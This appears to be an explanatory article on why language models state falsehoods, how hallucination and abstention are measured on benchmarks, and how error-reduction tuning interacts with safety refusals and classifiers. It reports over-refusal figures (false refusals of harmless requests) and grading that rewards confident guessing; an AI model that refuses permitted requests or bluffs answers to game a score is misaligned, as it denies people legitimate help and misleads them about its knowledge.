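# Reducing factual errors in large language models, and what it costs in capability and safeguards

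## Factual errors, admitted ignorance and refusal of harmful requests

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. Some of their answers are false, and these usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Developers try to reduce these errors by connecting the model to outside sources, training it to say when it does not know, or adjusting its internal signals while it runs. Any of these methods may also change how many questions the model still answers correctly, how well it does other work, and how it handles requests for help with something dangerous.

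### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and a "7-billion-parameter model" has seven billion of them. Training sets their values. What a model can state about Cleopatra depends on the same numbers as its grammar, and the network holds no list of facts that an engineer could look up and correct.

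Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The Olmo team repeated this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, then over another 100 billion chosen to improve maths, code and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as in a quiz. Pretraining favours true sentences only to the extent that they are also more probable.

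Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Preference tuning shows the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and moves it towards the better one. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, the team took the better response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse from a model about fifty times smaller. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training moves it towards those that earn a higher reward. The Olmo reward for a maths problem is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer and "I don't know" therefore both earn 0, so the model loses no reward by guessing.

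Safety training applies these techniques to harmful requests paired with responses that decline them or handle them safely. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from one such dataset and found that most of the refusals open with a stock refusal phrase and then give a reason. What the model learns from this training is stored in the same parameters as its knowledge of facts and grammar. Nothing in the procedure keeps them separate, so a method aimed at factual errors can disturb the handling of harmful requests, and vice versa.

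Developers also add filters and monitors outside the finished model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. These are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and outputs. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model answers in Fable 5's place. The term "safeguards" covers both these external systems and the safety training inside the model.

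### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a statement by a model that conflicts with verifiable facts about the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that the documents given to the model do not support, whether or not it is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine contains both errors. If the article never mentions Merck, a summary that correctly adds that Merck makes the vaccine contains only a faithfulness error, which misleads readers about what the article says. A summary can also be faithful but factually wrong if it repeats a mistake in the article.

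The broader term, hallucination, means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *HAD* (2025) defines it similarly, as output that seems credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context. These definitions are harder to apply to particular cases than they seem.

A model can make a factual error without inventing anything, because facts go out of date. A model whose training text ends in March will still name a minister who resigned in April. That claim was true when people wrote it but is false when the user reads it. Adding a date ("as of March") would make it true again.

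Language models also make factual errors by repeating popular misconceptions from their training text, and a model may give the same wrong answer every time. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, cite TruthfulQA, a test on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions, to point out that wrong answers need not come from random guessing.

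Invented citations, by contrast, never appeared in any text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies made-up content as factual fabrication, separate from factual inconsistency, which contradicts established knowledge. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte submitted a report to the Australian government, priced at A$440,000, that cited nonexistent academic sources and included a fake quotation from a federal court judgment. An invented reference is a factual error even if the claim it supports is correct, because citing a work asserts that the work exists.

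A lucky guess is better treated as a correct answer than as a hallucination, though it is weak evidence that the model is reliable. If a model with no information about two rivers picks the longer one by chance, its statement is true, and any test that checks only answers will mark it right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) nevertheless counts a correct statement as a hallucination when no training text supports it, on the ground that the reasoning has failed. This stricter definition reflects a real risk, since a user who relies on such a model may be wrong next time. But almost nobody outside the company that trained a model can search its training text, so the definition is close to unusable in practice.

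Critics dislike the word "hallucination". In computer vision, it once referred to something useful, adding plausible detail to a blurred image. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objected that applying the word to false text makes software sound human and passes off plain errors as quirks of the system. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. Others use "confabulation" or "fabrication", and in 2026 Emily Bender and Nanna Inie proposed "undesirable output". The metaphor is poor, but inconsistent definitions are a bigger problem for anyone reading the evidence. As *A comprehensive taxonomy* points out, research papers define the word differently, so two studies can both report a "hallucination rate" and count different things.

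### Two reasons to decline

A model can also decline to answer, for two different reasons. Abstention is declining because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A safety refusal is declining because answering could cause harm, and a false refusal is a safety refusal of a harmless request. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, and note that a model can refuse on safety grounds even when it is able to comply.

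Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built prompts that isolate the difference. One of their templates asks how to find the phone number for a target, which the researchers then fill in. Two prompts in that style would be:

- "How can I find the phone number for the Royal Institute of Cloud Farming?"
- "How can I find the phone number for the woman who lives at number 14?"

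No such institute exists, so the model should answer the first prompt by saying it has no record of it. The woman exists and may well have a phone, but the model should decline to protect her privacy. Neither reason would apply if the prompts asked about a public library instead. Son and colleagues started from 600 candidate pairs and kept 213 sets of four prompts on which all six of their models behaved as intended. Each set has two prompts the model should decline and two harmless counterparts.

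Some researchers use these terms differently. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) call any refusal to answer an abstention, whether the cause is an unanswerable question, low confidence or a conflict with human values. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) separate requests a model cannot fulfil from those it should not, but they concede that some requests are both. For example, both grounds apply when a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image.

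A test that puts every non-answer in one category cannot distinguish refusals from admitted ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, made up of 6,000 difficult factual questions. In its instructions for the AI model that grades the answers, a single category, "not attempted", covers refusals, blank answers and statements that the model does not know. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 20, its rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If a safety filter then blocks a random tenth of the questions, the model is left with 36 right, 36 wrong and 28 not attempted. Its rate drops to 56%, although it has become no better at recognizing what it does not know.

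Safeguards have affected published test scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind AA-Omniscience, tested Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the published score combines results from both models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), another tester's results page, records many refusals on biology and computer security, where Opus 4.8 was also used as a substitute. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, gives Vals AI's figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions: 93.18% correct with the older model's help, and 55.56% if every refusal counts as a failure. The lower figure alone would make Fable 5 look weak at science. Two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut these diversions by about 85%, which can change a test score without any change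 in what the underlying model knows.

### Having a fact and producing it

"The model does not know" can mean either that the model lacks the fact or that its parameters hold the fact but it fails to produce it in response to a particular question. Among missing facts, von Recum and colleagues list events that happened after the training text was collected and obscure matters that are recorded in a national archive but never entered that text.

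An experiment by Son and colleagues suggests that the second situation is common enough to matter. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), to decline questions beyond its knowledge. Its share of correct answers on TriviaQA, a quiz-style test, fell from 68% to 53%. A version given a further round of tuning, aimed at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, scored 67%. The safety examples are unlikely to have taught the model trivia, so most of the lost facts were presumably still in its parameters, and the first round had only taught it to withhold them. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies this gap between what a model represents and what it reads out by comparing six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

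Different training or a change to a model's internal signals may recover a fact that the model holds but does not produce, but if the model lacks the fact, the only remedies are to use an outside source or decline to answer.

Failing to produce a fact is also very different from lying. A liar says something they believe is false and wants others to believe it. When the tuned Gemma declined questions it could have answered, it gave a misleading picture of its own knowledge, but this was a side effect of training, and there is no sign that it served any purpose. A wrong answer to a quiz question does not show that a model is being deceptive. A researcher would also need evidence that the model represents the truth, and that it makes the false statement when doing so advances some goal but not otherwise.

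### What a tradeoff is

A method has a tradeoff when a gain on one measure reliably brings a loss on another in the same model. Son and colleagues' results show why "reliably" matters in this definition. The table gives percentages for three models as released, after tuning to decline unknown questions, and after both that tuning and safety tuning.

| Model | Wrong answers (TriviaQA) | Correct answers (GSM8K, school maths) | False refusals (XSTest) |
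|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 → 9 → 12 | 66 → 42 → 67 | 26 → 60 → 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 → 11 → 12 | 63 → 37 → 70 | 35 → 55 → 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 → 9 → 9 | 48 → 45 → 52 | 83 → 69 → 32 |

The first round of tuning cut wrong answers by more than half in every model, but maths scores fell in all three, steeply in two of them. False refusals rose sharply in Llama and Qwen and fell in Gemma, which had started from a very high level, so only two of the three results support the claim that this tuning makes models refuse harmless requests. Adding the second round removed the maths loss and kept most of the gain in factual reliability, so the loss after the first round does not show that every way of reducing errors must lower maths scores. The evidence for calling any of these effects reliable is limited, though, since only three small models were tested and the researchers chose this sequence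 of tuning because it did best on these same tests.

Comparing two released models cannot establish a tradeoff between hallucinating less and answering more questions correctly. In November 2025 Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, while Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly with a much lower hallucination rate. The three-point gap cannot be confidently attributed to caution, because the models came from different companies, with different training text and post-training, and any of these differences could account for it. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively, even though they answered the same share of questions correctly.

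## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, explain such answers in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that states unsupported dates, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training fails to remove the behaviour because most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

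### Facts that appear only once

The first step builds on a theorem by two of the same researchers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a base model generates false statements. They assumed nearly ideal conditions, so that nobody could blame the errors on bad data:

1. The world does not change, and each training document is an independent sample from the same distribution of texts.
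2. Each document states at most one fact, and the training text contains no falsehoods.
3. The facts are arbitrary. Someone who had read all the training text still could not tell which of the remaining claims were likelier to be true. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary in this sense, but 17 < 252,395 is not, because a rule settles it.
4. False claims of the same form far outnumber true ones.
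5. The model is calibrated to its training text. If it generates each of a group of claims with a certain probability, those claims turn up in real text with that probability on average.

Here the hallucination rate is the share of the model's generated claims that are false. Given these premises, the hallucination rate is very likely at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and two correction terms. These terms are small when the training set is large and falsehoods far outnumber truths.

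The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how much that text has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. About 20% of future sightings will be of species not yet in the log, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, if 20% of training facts appear once, about 20% of the facts in fresh text will be new to the model. A calibrated model generates unfamiliar claims about as often as fresh text contains them. But it has no way to pick out the true ones, so nearly all the unfamiliar claims it generates are false.

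The lower limit on a calibrated model's hallucination rate cannot be much higher than the once-seen rate, which is the share of training facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorizes the training facts and mixes in random unseen claims at the once-seen rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that.

The lower limit depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches state something found nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of its claims about lunches. Country capitals appear many times, so their limit is zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to be repeated, on authors' own pages and in several indexes, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest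 that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles, a cause their theorem does not cover.

### From generating text to judging it

The 2025 paper extends the result to models that respond to prompts and may say "I don't know". It also covers all kinds of errors, by comparing the task of writing a valid response with recognizing one.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are random errors. A judge must label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the judge: it labels a response valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

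error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model and the training text produce responses that the judge accepts.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge wrongly accepts a false response when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each such response adds 1/(2E) to the judge's error rate, because the E possible errors make up half the test in equal shares, but it adds more than 1/E to the model's own error rate. The judge wrongly rejects a valid response when the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability responses about as often as the training text does. All but a few of these are errors, because there are only V valid responses and each low-probability one has a probability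 of at most 1/E.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model produced the accepted responses too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the training text. Once training reaches an optimum, no such rescaling can improve the predictions.

Models also write errors when something other than a missing fact makes them misjudge an answer. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which make its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, spelled the word out and found the single D.

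### The birthday example in numbers

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of 365 equally likely dates a probability of 1/365. The judge accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364, because 364 of the dates are wrong, so it rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives a generation error of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

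Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements concern someone whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues' bound for this case starts from that 20% share and subtracts 2/364 (0.5 points), a correction for sample size (1.5 points) and δ, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Such a model will therefore give a false date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would do so at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound could not be much higher. With only 10,000 statements, the sample-size correction alone would be about 90 points, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

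Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. The writer of an obituary knew the date of birth. A base model learns how often obituaries state one, but it does not have the writer's knowledge. If some training texts admit ignorance, the model learns to admit it about as often, but not necessarily when it lacks the fact itself. This also helps explain the confident tone. Kalai and Vempala note that writers rarely break off a sentence to say "actually never mind, I have no idea", so a model that predicts text rarely does so either.

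### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under binary grading, as with the Olmo 3 maths reward, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth may give partial credit for abstaining.

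Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. They choose a confidence threshold t and award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, which gives the net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the version published in *Nature* corrects.) The table shows the expected total over 100 questions, where abstaining on all of them would earn 0.

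| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | Answering at 60% confidence | Answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +60 | +80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +20 | +60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | +20 |

At 60% confidence, answering pays under the first two rules but not under the third.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, adds an experiment on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The researchers applied a simple check to four models, in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows average scores per question without and with the check.

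| Model | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 1, unstated | Score with a penalty of 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In all four cases, the check lowered accuracy but also reduced errors, so a developer's decision to adopt it would depend on which of the two they measure. Stating the penalty raised every model's score even without the check, most of all for Grok 4, which suggests that the models can adjust how readily they answer. They don't adjust enough, because with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

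This is good evidence that which method looks better depends on the score. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards are why hallucinations persist, since the experiment did not train any model under different scores. Models also face other pressures. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews several explanations, including the tendency of human raters, whose judgements guide some post-training, to prefer responses that agree with them.

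The threshold rule also describes what an ideal test-taker should do, and training does not necessarily produce that behaviour. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning with such penalties can push a model towards abstaining on every question, including those it can answer.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a failure of control inside the model rather than a lack of knowledge. They studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. The difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27%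 of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that promote answering acted early, while parts that promote abstaining acted later and often too weakly. Training that rewards guesses could produce this imbalance, so the results are compatible with the grading argument. They are evidence against the idea that models answer such questions only because they have no internal sign of a problem.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

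Researchers had suspected before the OpenAI papers appeared that fine-tuning was another cause. If people write the example answers, some will contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and the model may then learn to state things for which it has no basis.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked the model each question many times, with varied prompts and some randomness, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts, and measured accuracy on separate questions as a proxy for hallucination.

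The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, where accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the models had not learned most of the unknown facts, and those facts had done little harm. After 50 passes, the models had learned everything in their training sets, and the unknown facts had reduced their accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on facts the original model always got right fell only from 40.5% to 40.0%. Across all runs, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the share of learned unknown facts rose. Removing the unknown facts from the training sets prevented most of the damage.

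Besides teaching the model to guess, training on unknown facts must have disrupted its recall of older facts. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts scored only 55.8%. If it had only learned to guess when it didn't know the answer, it would still have got these right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) takes up this idea and includes a mathematical "forgetting law". The 2024 experiment used one model and short factual questions. Its practical lesson is that fine-tuning is a risky way to add facts.

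### Whether models must hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala tell readers not to conclude from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that hallucination is inevitable, though the title suggests that it is. The 2025 paper gives a simple counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

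The bound does not constrain such a program, because δ is large. Suppose the training text always gives a date when someone's birthday comes up, and a model always says "I don't know" about people it has no information on. The model's most likely response never occurs in the training text, so δ equals 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem applies to models that imitate how often people state facts, and a model that abstains no longer does this.

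"Calibrated" has an unusual meaning in this title. Ordinarily, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model can assign each date a probability of 1/365, be perfectly calibrated in that sense, and still decline to name one. The theorem shows that avoiding falsehoods conflicts with reproducing the distribution of human text, not with being calibrated in the ordinary sense.

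Some other premises are also open to question. Real facts overlap and follow partial patterns, and Kalai and Vempala concede that this could lower the minimum rate of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework does not define truth apart from the training documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is true. This hardly matters for birthdays, because a random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and Vempala also say they could define facts independently of the documents without changing the result.

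Another argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarizes it, Xu and colleagues (2024) defined hallucination as a mismatch between a model and a function that gives the true answers, and proved that no language model can avoid it on every input. The proof does not show how common these failures are. If any output other than the true answer is a mismatch, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination, which is not what most people mean by the word. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) allows for abstention and studies the tradeoff between avoiding false answers and answering questions. A system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, so the hard problem is to avoid false answers while still guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions.

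Search also weakens the argument, because the birthday theorem assumes that the model has only its training sample to go on. A model that can look up the date doesn't have to guess, provided some page states it. But Kalai and colleagues warn that binary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find.

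Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) derives a limit for models that spend more computation on a question without getting new information. The share of questions answered wrongly is at least the share answered minus a ceiling on the share answered correctly. That ceiling depends on how much information the model holds. For birthdays about which it holds none, the formula gives a ceiling of about 12%, well above the 1 in 365 chance that a blind guess is right. A model that answers 90% of such questions must get at least 78% of all the questions wrong, however long it reasons. If it answers only 10%, the minimum is zero.

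## How factual reliability is measured

Tests of factual reliability have to count a model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones, because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. Tests combine the two counts in different ways, so a model can rank high on one and low on another.

### Three scores from one set of answers

In AA-Omniscience, a model answers difficult factual questions without documents or search. Jackson and colleagues tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model compares each response with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For example, if the question is the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but too coarse, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response saying that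 the model would have to look the figure up counts as not attempted.

If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model does not attempt a questions, the three scores are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which readers often miss. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents 4.2% as the share of factual questions on which Google's model hallucinates. But it also says the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers were at most 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or about 2 in every 100 questions. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explains the measure correctly. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 91% meant that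 it nearly always made up an answer when it didn't know one, yet it had the highest accuracy of any model tested.

Any two of the scores determine the third. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference, 12, is the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Since 21 questions in 100 were not answered correctly, the hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. The entry is also labelled "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model answered any questions the safeguards blocked, as with Fable 5.

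Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that at the high setting, the model's hallucination rate is 11% and its accuracy is 58%, ten points above that of Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows what these scores imply for every 100 questions. Small mismatches come from rounding.

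| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.6 | 37.4 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2.1 | 49.9 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score but gives more than five times as many wrong answers as Argon. It still ranks first on net score because that score deducts only one point for each wrong answer. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3, the three models would score about 43, 44 and 42, practically a tie. With their penalty of 9, the scores would be about −29, 16 and 29, reversing the order. These figures are rough, because a model told about the harsher penalty might abstain more often. Still, someone who uses a model to check drug doses has good reason to rank these three differently from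 someone who uses it for pub quizzes.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 now skips nine or gets them only partially right. If it learned the answers to five of those, it would still make 12 errors, but its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/16 (75%). The rate also feeds into the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. The five new correct answers would add 0.5 points through accuracy and remove 0.9 through the hallucination rate, lowering the model's index score by about 0.4 points even though it made no new errors.

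The rates of different models are also calculated from different questions. Fable 5.2's rate is based on the 21% of questions it does not answer correctly, which are presumably among the hardest, while Argon's is based on 52%. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is easier to interpret when comparing two models, provided accuracy is reported alongside it.

The net score also has a weakness, because a model that abstains every time scores 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. That model would now be far from the top. The leading score has since risen from 4.8 to 67, although the questions have also changed.

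### Short questions and popular misconceptions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. One worker wrote each question to have a single short answer that should not change over time, and a second worker answered it without seeing the first one's answer. The team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. For most questions, one of OpenAI's models also had to answer incorrectly. A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

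GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly. Because the questions were chosen from those that similar models had got wrong, this score is a poor guide to how often GPT-4o erred on questions people ordinarily ask. The same caution applies to AA-Omniscience, for which each question was tested on models from many companies to make sure that the final set was hard enough.

Wei and colleagues combine the results into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, the shares are 40% and 50%, and the F-score is 44%. The formula simplifies to twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions asked plus the number attempted (here 80/180). Another guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being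 right is more than half the current F-score. This model would gain by guessing at 23% confidence, whereas a guess raises the expected net score only when confidence is above 50%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, found wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics in SimpleQA. Their *SimpleQA Verified* cuts the set to 1,000 questions. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, settled cases where sources disagreed and specified how close a numerical answer has to be to count as correct.

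These tests mostly catch models that lack a fact. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to catch models that repeat what many people wrongly believe. One of its 817 questions is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. As far as anyone knows, nothing much happens, but many people believe it causes arthritis. The researchers had people judge whether each response was true, and trained a model to imitate those judgements. A response such as "I have no comment" counts as true, so they scored informativeness separately. The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

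Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about sixty times smaller. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate human text more closely, including its misconceptions. The larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form, which fits this explanation. They also gave more informative answers on TruthfulQA, so some of the smaller models' advantage came from true answers with little content. These results come from 2021 models trained mainly to continue text, and they can't be applied to today's assistants without new evidence.

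### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography can contain thirty true statements and five false ones, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks each statement separately. The tested models wrote biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model then split each biography into "atomic facts", statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, "Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about Warsaw and another about the prizes. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% when people checked the claims, and an automated version came within two points of the human scores.

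This method counts a true claim as an error if Wikipedia leaves it out. Omissions barely lower the score, apart from a penalty for very short responses, so a biography of ten safe sentences can score higher than a much more useful one.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, deals with both problems. Its LongFact set has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, each of which calls for a long answer. The checking program works in four steps:

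1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It drops claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. For each remaining claim, it sends queries to Google and decides whether the results support it.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of claims that the search results support, and a form of recall. To calculate recall, the researchers choose K, the number of supported claims a reader would want, and divide the number of supported claims in the answer by K, up to a maximum of 1. If K is 64, an answer with 32 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.64. An answer with 8 supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.125, so it scores only 0.22. These scores depend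 on K, which has no objectively correct value.

The program agreed with human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers sided with the program 76 times. This is decent evidence that the program is at least as good as hurried human checkers, though the researchers were judging their own tool. Another limitation is that every claim counts equally, so a wrong dose in a medical answer lowers the score only as much as a wrong middle name.

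### Summaries checked against a document

The company Vectara measures faithfulness errors. It gives each model a set of documents and asks for a summary of each one that uses only what the document states. A smaller model trained for this purpose then estimates how well the document supports the summary. Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries whose estimated support falls below a cut-off. A summary with one unsupported detail therefore counts the same as a summary with ten. A model that copied sentences from the document would do very well.

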